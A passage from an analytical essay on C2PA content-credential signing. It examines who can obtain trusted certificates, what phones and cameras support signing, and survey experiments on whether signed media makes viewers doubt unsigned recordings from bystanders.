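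It got some of what it wanted. It helped write the coalition's guiding principles, which cover privacy and possible misuse. When a technical proposal threatened privacy or risked misuse, its representatives could point to a text that every member had accepted instead of arguing for human rights from the beginning. But Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory doubt that this is enough. They thought it too early to know whether the coalition would put the mitigations ahead of commercial pressure, and they note that companies are free to ignore the guidance documents that contain much of the advice. They want a body independent of C2PA, the certificate authorities and the companies that use the standard. It could examine harmful products, even technically compliant ones, and recommend cancelling their certificates. In June 2025 it was still only a proposal.

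Such a body would help with the premise about the list, because someone outside the industry could challenge whoever keeps it. But as described, the body's main job would be to remove bad signers. A human rights group whose app had been refused a certificate would also need somewhere to appeal.

### The owner as adversary

Some software developers reach the same conclusion by asking whom a signing device has to guard against. They compare signing to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that stops people from copying films they have bought. A film player holds a secret key that unlocks the film, and its designers must hide that key from the player's owner, the person most likely to misuse it.

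Low Entropy's blog post *C2PA is just a stalking horse for DRM* (2023) applies this to cameras. A camera's signature can be trusted only if the owner cannot reach the key in its chip or alter the camera without permission, since otherwise she could sign anything in the manufacturer's name. The blogger thinks this restriction matters little for cameras, which few people modify, and much more for editing software. Almost every published picture has at least been resized, so editing programs must sign too, and a program on the user's own computer must then hide its key from her. The alternative is to edit on a company's servers, where she has even less control.

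The comparison is plausible because C2PA's own technical documents describe attestation, in which a device proves cryptographically that its hardware and software are in an approved state. According to C2PA, software can use attestation to prove its identity and the security of the device it runs on. A phone whose owner has replaced its operating system will usually fail this check. Some people replace it to cheat at games, but others do so to get round censorship. The WITNESS study mentions users in China and Myanmar who wanted apps that were blocked there. In 2019 Truepic and Serelay, another commercial tool, still accepted recordings from such phones but marked them as coming from an unreliable system.

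*A Critical Look at C2PA*, a blog post on yumechi.jp, argues more broadly that no trusted authority could certify open-source software, because anyone can modify the code and make it sign false statements. That would shut out free drawing programs such as Krita and GIMP. The claim is too strong for phones, where an app can publish its code and keep its key in a secure chip, while the phone attests which version of the app is running. But a user who changes the app loses the attestation, and everyone has to trust the phone maker.

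Another weakness in the comparison with DRM is that DRM restricts what the owner of a film can do with it, whereas a signing phone lets its owner film, edit and publish whatever she likes. It withholds the manufacturer's signature only if she has altered the device. She loses something valuable only if people have come to expect that signature, so the argument from DRM also needs the premise that they do.

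It does, however, expose a drawback in the case for signing. The previous section found that a signature helps a stranger because viewers can rely on it without trusting her. That works only if she could not have forged the signature herself, so the key must be hidden from her. If she had full control of her phone, a doubtful viewer would have only her word. To vouch for an honest bystander, the manufacturer has to treat her as a possible forger. Even a critic may think this acceptable for some uses. In a later, longer post, the blogger at Low Entropy grants that tracing genuine material to its source may be more feasible than labelling fakes.

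### What "opt-in" answers

Since 2021, C2PA has given its critics much the same reply, which is that the standard is open to everyone, nobody has to use it, and it does not determine whether a picture is true. C2PA adds that some people will have legitimate reasons not to sign, and that viewers should not dismiss their work for being unsigned.

This is a fairly good answer to the complaint about surveillance, because the Yemeni activists could turn the data off and a filmer who never signs leaves no manifest to trace. It is a poor answer to the premise about expectation, because the bystander can choose whether to sign but can't control what strangers conclude when she doesn't. As more people opt in, staying out puts her at a greater disadvantage, as calculated above, even if nobody compels her to sign. The coalition's own table of harms includes "forced association", meaning that people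 may have to take part to sell their work or be ranked well on social media.

The statement that provenance makes no judgement of truth has a similar weakness. It describes the software accurately, but yumechi.jp objects that people, unlike machines, can't completely disregard an irrelevant signal, however hard they try. A reader who doubts an article may still trust it a little more because a reputable agency signed the picture. C2PA evidently sees this risk, since overconfidence in technical signals is one of the seven harms it rated high throughout.

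The opt-in principle could survive if platforms treated unsigned recordings no worse than before. In 2019 WITNESS asked social media companies how users could opt out without automatic distrust or lower ranking. In its 2021 mitigations, C2PA said it did not expect large platforms to require signed files, and recommended warning them of the risks if they did. C2PA cannot make platforms heed such warnings, although Google and Meta, which run some of the largest, sit on its steering committee. It cannot bind legislators either. Goedecke thinks wide adoption will probably need more regulation, and that a future European rule might plausibly require all images to be tagged. Such a rule would make signing compulsory for anyone it covered.

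## Who may sign, and who decides

Signing a recording is optional, but anyone who wants to do it needs a product that somebody else has approved. C2PA approves most such products through its conformance programme, which opened on 4 June 2025, and Apple approves its own phones. Neither assesses individual users, so whether the woman at the bus stop can sign depends on who made her phone or camera app and what they had to do to get it approved. The premises about unequal access and control of the list therefore depend on how approval works and what approved products cost.

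### A small group applies

Suppose a group that documents police violence has written its own camera app and wants checking tools to report the recordings as trusted. C2PA charges no licence fee for its specification, and the Content Authenticity Initiative, a community Adobe founded in 2019 to promote the technology, gives away code for signing files. But signing a file with this code isn't enough to make the signature trusted. DigiCert (2026), a company that sells certificates, warns that only products that have passed C2PA's evaluation can get a certificate from an authority on the trust list.

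The group first submits a form expressing interest. It must then sign a legal agreement with C2PA, send in diagrams and documentation, and settle any questions with the programme's staff, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Much of the work is writing a security document, for which C2PA supplies a template. The group describes itself, its app and every system the app relies on, and explains how the app creates and stores signing keys and what would stop someone from misusing them. C2PA also considers whether the app writes manifests correctly and follows the rules for certificates, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate authority SSL.com.

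If the app passes, C2PA issues a conformance letter and adds the app to a public list. The applicant takes the letter to a certificate authority, which runs its own checks. One such authority, SSL.com, confirms that the organisation is a registered business, is actually operating and has an authorised contact. It then checks the product and issues the certificate.

Those checks could be the hardest step for this group. Unlike a camera maker, an informal collective may have no registration papers, and people working against their own government may not want their names in a company's files. The police force in the example has a much easier route because it can buy software from a company that has already passed. IPTC names seven approved commercial products that organisations can build into their publishing systems. The group could buy one of these too, but it would be signing finished files.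 A signature that software adds afterwards records what the software did, and is weaker evidence of what a camera captured.

Money matters less at this stage. C2PA lets certificate authorities set their own prices, and SSL.com gives each approved product one free basic certificate for a year, with 10,000 trusted timestamps. The company reserves device-specific certificates and those at the higher security level for enterprise customers, according to its product page, *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*. A camera app on thousands of phones would probably need these enterprise certificates.

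### How closely C2PA looks

The programme began largely on trust. Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025) contains notes on a talk given weeks before the launch by Scott Perry, a governance consultant who helped design the programme. He said applicants would at first declare for themselves that they met the requirements, because "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable". Independent assessors were to start checking applicants later.

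*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the security study of the standard mentioned earlier, examined version 0.1 of the programme and concluded that it certified products "without technical review or defined requirements". Perry's remark supports the complaint about review. The complaint about requirements fits less well with the detailed security requirements that C2PA now publishes, although these may have changed since version 0.1. C2PA's FAQs describe a "conformance and security evaluation", but evaluating documents that the applicant wrote is a much weaker check than testing the product in a laboratory.

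Light checking helps the group with the camera app, which could never afford a laboratory. It also lets in careless companies, and every approved product that signs things it shouldn't makes trusted signatures less convincing for everyone. Stricter checks would protect that trust but make signatures more expensive to get. C2PA has said it intends to move towards stricter checks, and in 2025 it was also planning to charge a fee for the programme itself.

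### What the levels demand of a phone

Each approved product has an assurance level, which C2PA writes into its certificates. Two levels exist so far, though slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), the Linux Foundation's body for digital trust projects, show that four are planned. Level 1 covers signing by software, including editing programs and cloud services. At Level 2, the signing key must be kept in secure hardware, and the product must provide fresh evidence of its condition when requesting a certificate.

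Google's Pixel 10, for example, creates the signing key itself and protects it with a security chip (Google, 2025). The phone then sends Google's certificate authority an attestation covering the key, the app and the state of the phone. The authority checks that the request comes from a genuine app on a secure device, then issues a certificate without asking for the user's name or account. An unknown witness with a Pixel therefore gets the same certificate as a well-known one, which is what the human rights groups hoped for.

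In September 2025, Google noted that only Android apps could reach Level 2 on a phone so far. Other Android developers can use the same attestation tools, so the group could also aim for Level 2, but only on phones with the necessary chip features.

A phone whose owner has replaced its operating system would probably fail Google's check, whether the owner did it to forge pictures or to get around censorship, because the attestation doesn't record motives. The phone would still take pictures, but without signing them.

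An authority could be less strict and still check devices. Android's attestation can identify a replacement operating system that is intact, so an authority could examine such a system and decide to accept it. C2PA also allows a device to receive a certificate at a lower level than its product's maximum. An old phone that no longer gets security updates might reasonably get a Level 1 certificate instead of a refusal, since Google concedes that its guarantees depend on current updates. The certificate's usefulness to the owner would depend on whether checking tools show readers how the levels differ.

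### The keepers of the list

C2PA's steering committee governs the programme, and a conformance task force runs it from day to day. According to Trust over IP's notes, the legal agreements include procedures for mediation and dispute resolution. Refused applicants would most need an appeal to someone outside the coalition, but neither those notes nor C2PA's FAQs mention one.

Certificate authorities go through the programme too. C2PA (2025) states that any organisation can join the trust list if it runs an authority and follows C2PA's certificate policy, which sets requirements at least as strict as industry best practice. The FAQs call the list "curated". In March 2026, Wondrasek (2026) could confirm two authorities, DigiCert and SSL.com. Tauth Labs, which sells authentication to communications firms, financial companies and local governments, has also announced its admission. DigiCert,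 SSL.com and Google are all American companies, so American sanctions could prevent them from serving some applicants, even those with good apps.

Some companies have several roles at once. Google sits on the steering committee, issues certificates, and makes a phone and a camera app that need them. It also owns YouTube, which uses C2PA data to mark videos as made with a camera. Sony co-chairs the committee and sells signing to owners of its cameras. None of this shows that C2PA has refused anyone unfairly, and these companies have a good reason to keep forgers off the list, because people would trust their own signatures less if forgers got on it. But a developer whose app competes with theirs, or embarrasses a government they do business with, has to rely on them to be fair.

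The list is still short. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) reports that 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026, and that more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. This is slow growth for a standard meant to cover the world's cameras, although the programme was then less than a year old. Anyone can search the current list online.

Early signers that relied on the frozen interim list will have to apply to the new programme if they want to keep signing after their certificates expire. C2PA describes this as an incentive to upgrade. It leaves early adopters' customers dependent on the manufacturer, since a photographer can't submit a camera whose maker has lost interest.

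### "Issued by an unknown source"

If the group gives up on approval, it can still sign with a certificate it makes itself, but a reader who checked the file would see a warning. C2PA published sample files signed with its free tool's test certificate. That certificate was not on the Verify website's early list, so the site showed the message "This Content Credential was issued by an unknown source."

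The message is accurate, and a softer one would be unsafe because forgers can issue themselves certificates too. But to a reader unfamiliar with certificates, "unknown source" sounds like a finding about the recording. The woman at the bus stop might be more likely to be believed with no signature than with one that produces this warning, even though the signed file carries more information.

This kind of trust always depends on a particular list. A demonstration page by IPTC checked sample files against two lists, its own and an early one from the Content Authenticity Initiative. Some files passed both and others only one. Christian Paquin, who worked on the design of such lists, says that whoever does the checking, whether a tool, a platform or a person, is responsible for choosing the list. Human rights groups could in principle publish a list of apps they had examined, and a newsroom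 could add it to its tools. The police clip doesn't need an added list, because approved tools already consult C2PA's.

### The list for news publishers

The second certificate that carries a publisher's name needs its own trust list, which IPTC keeps. The working group behind the extension for names has made it one of the standard lists that every compliant checking tool must support. This gives IPTC, a news industry body, an official part in deciding which publishers' names readers can rely on.

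To join, a publisher fills in a short form, then a questionnaire about its news output and its company. IPTC approves or rejects the application on behalf of its media provenance committee. It checks that the applicant publishes journalistic news but does not judge whether the news is good or true. An early expansion of the list added the news agencies Agence France-Presse and NTB, and the public broadcasters France Télévisions and RTÉ. The certificate costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year, and IPTC warns that fitting signing into a newsroom's systems costs more.

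The body that approves signers has good reason to judge only whether an applicant publishes news. If it also assessed accuracy, it would be deciding which newspapers deserve belief, and governments would press it to exclude their critics. The drawback is that a careful agency and a dishonest daily paper will carry the same mark.

Freelance photographers and bystanders have no obvious place on a list of publishers. A neighbourhood group that films evictions and posts the footage might count as a publisher, if IPTC accepted its output as journalism and it could answer questions about its company. Most witnesses will have to give their recordings to a publisher that signs in its own name, which is roughly how unknown witnesses have reached the public for decades. The signature adds little for them, since readers already tended to believe a picture from Agence France-Presse. It does help a publisher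 whose pictures are reposted elsewhere, because its name can stay with the file if the site doesn't strip the data.

### What a person can buy

In practice, whether someone without a newsroom can sign their photos depends on which devices in the shops support signing. Pixel 10 phones automatically add Content Credentials to every photo taken with the built-in camera app. A protected clock lets the phone create trusted timestamps offline, as long as it has synchronised before and stays switched on. This removes one of the obstacles WITNESS found in 2019, when the tools it studied worked best online.

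Apple's Reference Image needs an iPhone 18 Pro, which starts at $1,199, according to The Next Web's *Apple’s iPhone 18 Pro has variable aperture, and no Siri AI*. The feature works only with the phone's main camera. Apple (2026) offers other companies' apps a way to display reference images, but its announcement mentions no way for those apps, including human rights apps, to make them.

Whether owners can sign photographs also depends on where they live. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* reported that the feature would be missing in China at launch, which Apple attributed to "regulatory requirements". In the EU, owners could develop and view reference images at launch but could not take them, so a resident of Paris could examine a New Yorker's signed photograph but not take one with the same phone. MacTechNews' *Echtheitsbeweis bei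 Fotos* pointed out that Apple gave no reason for imposing the European restriction.

Among camera makers, Sony has the clearest prices. Its *Camera Authenticity Solution* charges individuals $24.99 a year for a licence that lets a supported camera sign. To share a link to a report on a picture, the owner also needs a reporting plan. The free plan covers one report a month, with a bonus in the first month. The next plan covers thirty reports a month for $7.99 a month, so the licence and plan together cost about $121 a year. Sony has a separate service for news organisations.

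The licence lets Sony's cameras record evidence that the subject was a real, three-dimensional scene rather than a picture on a screen, a feature phone owners might also want. This evidence counters the attack described in the opening section, in which someone photographs a monitor. However, the owner must buy and activate the licence before taking the picture, and as of December 2026 the individual service covers only still images.

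None of the three offers, as their makers presented them, includes signed video. Google's announcement covered photos, Apple's feature makes still images, and Sony explicitly excludes video. The woman at the bus stop made a video because a photograph of a man on the ground would not have shown eleven blows. Even with one of these devices, she would have had no signed video to post. Sony also sells a professional camcorder that signs video, so people who film for a living can sign their footage sooner than bystanders can.

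Other makers help even less. Samsung signs only images edited with AI, and Nikon withdrew its service after a flaw discussed in a later section. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) asked every camera manufacturer why progress was so slow. Many were waiting for news publications to adopt the system, while the publications were waiting for cameras that supported it.

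Few people own any of these devices yet. Pixels are a small part of the world's phones, and the iPhone 18 Pro has been on sale only since September. Signed images are therefore rare online. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 images, about one in 450, in a crawl that ran to July 2026. On these numbers, the premise about unequal access is already true, since organisations and owners of expensive equipment can sign and most other people cannot. This does not yet do much harm, because hardly any pictures are signed, even by institutions.

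### Would free certificates fix it?

Supporters of signing can point to the web, where access was once unequal in much the same way. A site owner who wanted a secure connection usually had to buy a certificate each year, and many small sites went without. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by a non-profit, began issuing free certificates to the public. Software on the site's server requests a certificate, and the authority sends back a random value to publish at the site's address. If the value appears there, the requester must control the address, and the authority issues the certificate without anyone reading an application.

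Browsers then began to warn users about sites without a certificate. Google's Chrome marked unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers "Not secure" from January 2017, and all unencrypted pages from July 2018. By then free certificates had been available for two and a half years, so a site owner could usually remove the warning in an afternoon.

If viewers start to doubt unsigned recordings before signing them on a camera becomes free and easy, the doubt will fall on people who had no way to sign, whereas if easy signing comes first, it will fall mainly on people who chose not to. Most phones still can't sign, so the doubt could well come first.

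Making certificates free would not be enough, because a camera is harder to verify than a website. Anyone can check over the internet whether an applicant controls a web address, but a certificate authority can't tell remotely whether a request comes from a camera or from a program on a forger's laptop. It needs a statement from a chip whose maker built a secret key into it at the factory. The statement must also cover the software, since a genuine phone running a malicious app could sign anything. Every free certificate for a camera would therefore depend on a chip maker that agreed to vouch for the hardware and on someone who had examined the app.

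A camera equivalent of Let's Encrypt would need several things that the web version did not:

- Cheap phones would need chips capable of attestation, and their makers would have to let independent apps and authorities use it. Android's tools go some way towards this.
- Someone other than the applicant would have to pay for reviewing apps, because people have to do that work and it can't be automated away. A charity could do it for human rights tools, much as donors and sponsors pay for Let's Encrypt.
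- The authority would have to work on a very large scale. Google uses each certificate for one photo, so that nobody can link a person's pictures through them. If a hundred million phones each took five photos a day, that would mean 500 million certificates daily. Reusing certificates would be cheaper but would weaken the protection.
- Phone makers would have to sign video as well as photos, and do it by default, since a witness rarely has time to prepare.

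Google has already met part of this list for its own customers. A Pixel owner gets certificates automatically, and the main expense is the phone. More people will be able to sign as the same features reach cheaper models, and a defender of signing can fairly argue that the unfairness will shrink as people replace their phones. The owner of the four-year-old phone at the bus stop would probably have a newer one by then.

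Until it is, it could make only a weaker signature, from software, though that might still be worth having. If such signatures were three times as common on genuine recordings as on fakes, one would raise a viewer's estimate of the chance that a stranger's recording is genuine from 50 per cent to 75, compared with about 95 for the stronger signature in the earlier example. She would gain that much only if the checking tool accepted the app and told the viewer what kind of signature it was.

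## Whether an unsigned recording is doubted

Most recordings will carry no signature for years, and the case against signing depends on how viewers judge them. A viewer who reasoned perfectly would need to know *a*, the share of genuine recordings that carry a trusted signature, and *f*, the share of fakes that do. A genuine recording is unsigned with probability 1 − *a* and a fake with probability 1 − *f*, so a viewer who finds no signature should multiply his odds that the recording is genuine by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *f*).

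Suppose forgers can almost never get a trusted signature, so *f* is close to zero. Suppose also that if signatures did not exist, the viewer would give a video an 80 per cent chance of being genuine, or odds of four to one. The table shows how likely he should think the video is to be genuine when he finds it unsigned. All the figures are illustrative.

| Genuine recordings with a signature | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the unsigned video is genuine |
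|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.95 | 79 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.5 | 67 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 0.1 | 29 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 0.01 | 4 per cent |

If nine in ten genuine recordings are signed and fakes never are, an unsigned video is more likely genuine than fake only if the probability that it was genuine was above about 91 per cent before anyone checked for a signature.

The penalty for not signing shrinks if forgers get signatures too. With *a* at 90 per cent and *f* at 50, the viewer multiplies his odds by 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the video ends at 44 per cent. But a signature is of little use if half of all fakes carry one. The better C2PA keeps forgers out, the more credibility an honest person loses by not signing.

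### Whose signing rate counts

The table assumes that everyone signs at the same rate. Suppose people with old or cheap phones sign only 5 per cent of their genuine recordings, but viewers assume they sign 90 per cent. If viewers initially think a video from this group is 80 per cent likely to be genuine, they will lower that to 29 per cent when they see it is unsigned. Viewers who knew which phones the group used should lower it only to 79 per cent.

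Those viewers needn't be careless. Suppose there are 1,000 genuine recordings, 100 from this group and 900 from people with newer phones, who sign 99 per cent of the time. Of the 1,000, 896 are signed, so a viewer who assumes that 90 per cent of genuine recordings are signed is about right. But 95 of the 104 unsigned recordings come from the group with old phones. A viewer who can't tell which phone made an unsigned video can do no better than estimate a 29 per cent chance that it is genuine, and nearly all the genuine recordings this viewer wrongly doubts come from that group.

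But hardly anyone scrolling through a feed does this calculation. People may not notice that a signature is missing, or they may distrust an unsigned recording far more than the calculation justifies, and only experiments can show which.

### What viewers did with an incomplete record

In the most detailed experiment, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a copy of a Twitter feed with seven images and two videos. Most items came from the archives of the fact-checking site Snopes, so the researchers knew the story behind each one. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with a claim about each item and how much they trusted the item to give reliable information. They then rated the same nine items again, with a small icon on each that opened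 a C2PA-style history.

About half the participants saw only histories that looked normal. The others saw some marked "incomplete", meaning somebody had edited the file without updating the record, and some marked "invalid", meaning somebody had tampered with the record. The researchers did not explain these words, because platforms seldom explain their labels.

When the histories showed that a picture had been doctored, agreement with the false claim fell by 0.8 to 0.9 of a point. Honest items gained only about 0.2 of a point from a normal history in the feeds that mixed all three kinds, and nothing measurable in the other feeds.

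Honest items with a flawed history lost much more credibility. Participants who saw a real news article marked "incomplete" rated its accuracy 0.43 points lower and their trust in it 0.48 points lower than those who saw it with a normal history. Marking a real article "invalid" lowered its accuracy rating by 1.16 points, more than a quarter of the scale's range. The "incomplete" mark made no detectable difference on a doctored picture, perhaps because the history already revealed the doctoring.

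Three of the five researchers worked for Adobe or the BBC, both founders of C2PA, so they had no incentive to find this unfavourable result. The researchers think viewers confuse the credibility of the record with that of the picture. One participant wanted "incomplete credentials" replaced by something "more condemning", such as "unreliable source". Yet cropping a picture in an old program can be enough to make its record incomplete. The researchers also warn that someone could maliciously damage a record to make people doubt what it is attached to.

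How far this applies to the woman at the bus stop is uncertain, because every item in the second round had an icon, so nobody rated an item with no record alongside items that had one. People notice a visible warning, such as an "incomplete" mark, more readily than the lack of any mark on an unsigned video. A couple of participants said they would have missed even the icons without the introduction beforehand. The harm to unsigned recordings may therefore be smaller than the experiment suggests, at least until viewers learn to look for the mark.

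A smaller effect went the other way. Items with a normal history scored slightly better, by 0.08 of a point for trust and 0.09 for accuracy, when other items in the feed had flawed histories. So viewers judged marked items partly by the other items around them. If they do the same with unmarked items, how they rate her video will depend partly on how many signed ones surround it.

### Labels on fakes have the opposite effect

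The evidence about unmarked items is better where the mark is a warning. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, put fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. In their first experiment, with 5,271 participants, the warnings modestly lowered belief in the headlines that carried them, but participants who saw warnings judged the unmarked headlines more accurate than did a control group that saw none. Readers apparently took the lack of a warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline.

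Their second experiment asked 1,568 participants which headlines they would consider sharing. The control group would consider sharing about 30 per cent of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, people would consider sharing about 36 per cent of the unmarked false ones. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, that figure fell to about 27 per cent, slightly below the control group's. Marking true headlines therefore removed the advantage that unmarked false ones had gained from the warnings. Headlines are not videos, but critics of signing predict this pattern, and it appeared among ordinary readers after a few minutes.

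*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the implied truth effect persists even when researchers tell participants how the labels work. The paper also describes an experiment in which people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust in it only when readers thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. As in the feed experiment, people's beliefs about the whole collection changed how they judged a single item.

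AI labels have since produced a similar effect with pictures. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people who rated true and false news posts illustrated with either human-made or AI-generated images. Participants relied on the labels instead of judging the claims. Labelling the AI images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with those images, but also more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images and more hesitant about true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

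C2PA's records can both identify AI output and vouch for camera recordings, and these two uses have opposite effects on a file with no mark. Let *m* be the share of fakes that carry an AI label, and assume that no fake gets a camera signature and no genuine recording gets an AI label. A viewer who finds neither mark should multiply the odds that the file is genuine by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *m*). If platforms label 40 per cent of fakes and cameras sign 5 per cent of genuine recordings, the video's probability of being genuine rises from 80 per cent to 86. If cameras sign 90 per cent, it falls to 40 per cent, compared with 29 per cent if there were no AI labels. An unmarked recording becomes more credible when fakes carry labels more often than genuine recordings carry signatures, and less credible when the reverse is true.

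Most signatures found online now come from AI generators, as Goedecke's figures in an earlier section suggested. For now, then, a bystander might benefit from the system without taking part in it. The benefit would be undeserved in one respect, since a forger who removes the label from a fake gets it too.

### The liar's dividend

People embarrassed by a recording usually respond to it, and the simplest response is to say it's fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the advantage of saying so the liar's dividend. It grows as fakes improve, because a denial that would once have sounded absurd becomes plausible.

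The main evidence that the dividend exists comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants were shown real political scandals, followed by made-up responses from the politicians involved. When the scandal was reported in writing, politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologised. The same denial was largely ineffective against video.

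This evidence suggests that people need signatures least for video, since viewers already refused to accept that what they had watched was fake. It also supports Rini's argument that people treat watching a recording as almost like seeing the event. But the experiments predate today's AI video, and people now have much more reason to doubt what they see. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people sorted difficult real and AI-generated pictures correctly 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) did better but still mistook about a quarter of the authentic photographs for AI. Participants in both studies knew to look for fakes, as viewers do once a spokesman has called a recording fake.

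A signature makes a recording harder to dismiss as fake, but it also gives liars a new argument against unsigned recordings. The police spokesman in the arrest example could truthfully say that his force's clip carries a trusted signature and the bystander's doesn't. He could add that real footage is signed these days. Suppose viewers would otherwise think the bystander's video 80 per cent likely to be genuine. If they assume that 5 per cent of genuine recordings are signed, the missing signature lowers that figure to 79 per cent. If he persuades them that 90 per cent are signed, the figure falls to 29. He can do this without forging anything or saying anything about what the video shows. Changing what viewers expect may be easier than convincing them that a particular video is fake.

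Labels can also help him directly. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes "reversal" attacks that make authentic recordings appear synthetic. *Content Authenticities* (Moruzzi, Tallyn and colleagues, 2025) reports that when LinkedIn and Meta began to label AI content, they marked whole images as AI-generated even if somebody had used AI on only a small region. An opponent could exploit this by altering a patch of sky in the bystander's video with an AI tool and reposting it. A platform that labelled files this way would then tell people that the beating was AI-generated. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where in a file the edits occurred, which would reveal the trick to anyone who looked. Lawyers also dismiss genuine recordings as fake in court, where the judge can demand more than a denial.

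### What platforms keep and what they show

None of this affects viewers unless they can tell signed recordings from unsigned ones, and on social media they mostly can't. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted the C2PA format, but to identify AI-generated content. YouTube is unusual in marking genuine videos made with a camera. The format has worked poorly even as a warning. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin. Signed genuine recordings go through the same upload systems, so viewers may not learn their origin either.

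Platforms have a defensible reason to remove signatures, because recompression breaks them. If a platform kept the old manifest, honest people's recordings would appear with a broken record, and in Feng and colleagues' experiment a broken record did far more damage than a normal one did good. The platform would do better to check the signature on upload, record the result in a new manifest and sign that, much as the newspaper's editing program does with a cropped photograph. Readers would then have to trust the platform's account of what it had checked.

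Young and colleagues want platforms to let users download the full manifest or open it in another tool. They also want platforms to show the public only results that justify high confidence, or at least to make weaker results look clearly different. This would spare people misleading labels, but it could make a recording with a weak signature look much like an unsigned one, which would remove some of the benefit that software signing might offer owners of old phones. The researchers, whose study came from a company that co-founded C2PA, also acknowledge the danger for people without signatures. They call for research and agreement on display choices to help keep "legitimate, authentic media without provenance" from being discredited.

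Records get lost inside newsrooms too. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, a column on the Japanese news site ITmedia, explains that Adobe Premiere can handle signed video but specialised news-editing programs can't. Servers and encoders also need upgrading before a signature can get from the camera to a viewer's television. Sony has added video signing to some cameras besides its first signing camcorder, but broadcasters cannot film everything with those. Among other things, the column advises broadcasters to measure how many credentials survive their own workflow.

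Few images are signed, so viewers can infer little from a missing signature, though estimates of how few differ. IPTC's web crawl found a manifest in about one image in 450. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports that Uravation, a Japanese company, found C2PA data in 5.8 per cent of 31,734 images that people put through its AI-image checker. The second rate is about 26 times the first, probably because people submit pictures they already suspect and AI generators often attach credentials. Neither count measures *a*, since both include AI images. But even if 5.8 per cent of genuine recordings carried signatures, a missing one would lower confidence in the example video only from 80 per cent to 79.

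Ranking is much harder for researchers to observe than labels. A platform could show unsigned videos to fewer people without telling anyone, and the woman at the bus stop would see only that few people had watched hers. This could harm her more than a blank report, because viewers can't weigh a video they never see. A public warning like Chrome's "Not secure" label would at least let her see what was happening and complain.

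### What Ukraine's public broadcaster decided

Ukraine is a hard test, because fakes and accusations of fakery are part of the war. CEETV reported in July 2026 that the country's public broadcaster, Suspilne Ukraine, had begun signing its own journalism. It started with photographs, in a trial version under editorial testing, with audio and video to follow. Readers of its website can open a "cr" mark on a picture to see who published it and what changes were made. The BBC's charity, BBC Media Action, paid for two professional cameras that sign pictures and for services to transfer and process the photographs securely. SSL.com donated the certificates, including one that carries the broadcaster's name.

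Broadcasters met in Tokyo on 13 October 2026 for a media provenance summit hosted by the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union (ABU), and Ukraine's experience was on the programme. Reporting from the summit, 小寺 argues that the purpose of C2PA has reversed. In this account, people once hoped signatures would help expose fakes, but now that AI fakes are hard to spot by eye, the practical problem is how to sign what is real.

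Signing its images makes sense for a national broadcaster even if hardly anyone opens the mark. Suspilne controls its own website, so no platform strips the record there, and an editor elsewhere who receives a supposed Suspilne photograph can compare it with the signed original. Neither use requires viewers to suspect unsigned pictures, but Suspilne's description of the project comes close to suggesting that they should. Viktoriia Murovana, a senior producer, said that its original content "can be quickly distinguished from synthetic content", and a developer on the project said readers should be able to tell whether to trust a picture without learning any cryptography. A signature can show that an image came from Suspilne, but Feng and colleagues found that it can be mistaken for a verdict on the image itself. A reader who picks up that habit on a broadcaster's website may then doubt a witness's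 unsigned video on Telegram.

The project also shows what signing requires of an institution in difficult conditions. Suspilne, a national broadcaster, used donated cameras and certificates and had help from BBC engineers and a volunteer mentor. The mentor, Tim Murphy, became interested in the field while newsrooms were checking videos from journalists and witnesses in Ukraine by hand. Newsrooms will still have to do that work despite Suspilne's signature. If a resident films a missile strike on an ordinary phone, somebody still has to verify the video by matching the buildings and shadows. If Suspilne then signs and publishes it, the record will confirm only that Suspilne was the publisher.

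### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test directly whether signed recordings make people doubt unsigned ones. Participants would scroll through a feed of short videos, some genuine and some fake, and rate how likely each was to be genuine. The researchers would assign each participant at random to a feed in which 0, 5, 50 or 90 per cent of the genuine videos carried a mark showing that a camera had signed them. Every feed would include the same dozen unsigned videos, half of them genuine, and the researchers would compare only the ratings of those dozen.

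If the genuine unsigned videos scored the same in every feed, the critics' premise about expectation would be wrong, at least for viewers new to the marks. If the scores fell as the marks multiplied, the formula at the start of this section would show whether they had fallen too far. The experiment includes unsigned fakes because some extra doubt is healthy. If belief in the fakes fell more than belief in the genuine videos, viewers would have become better judges overall, even though bystanders would be believed less.

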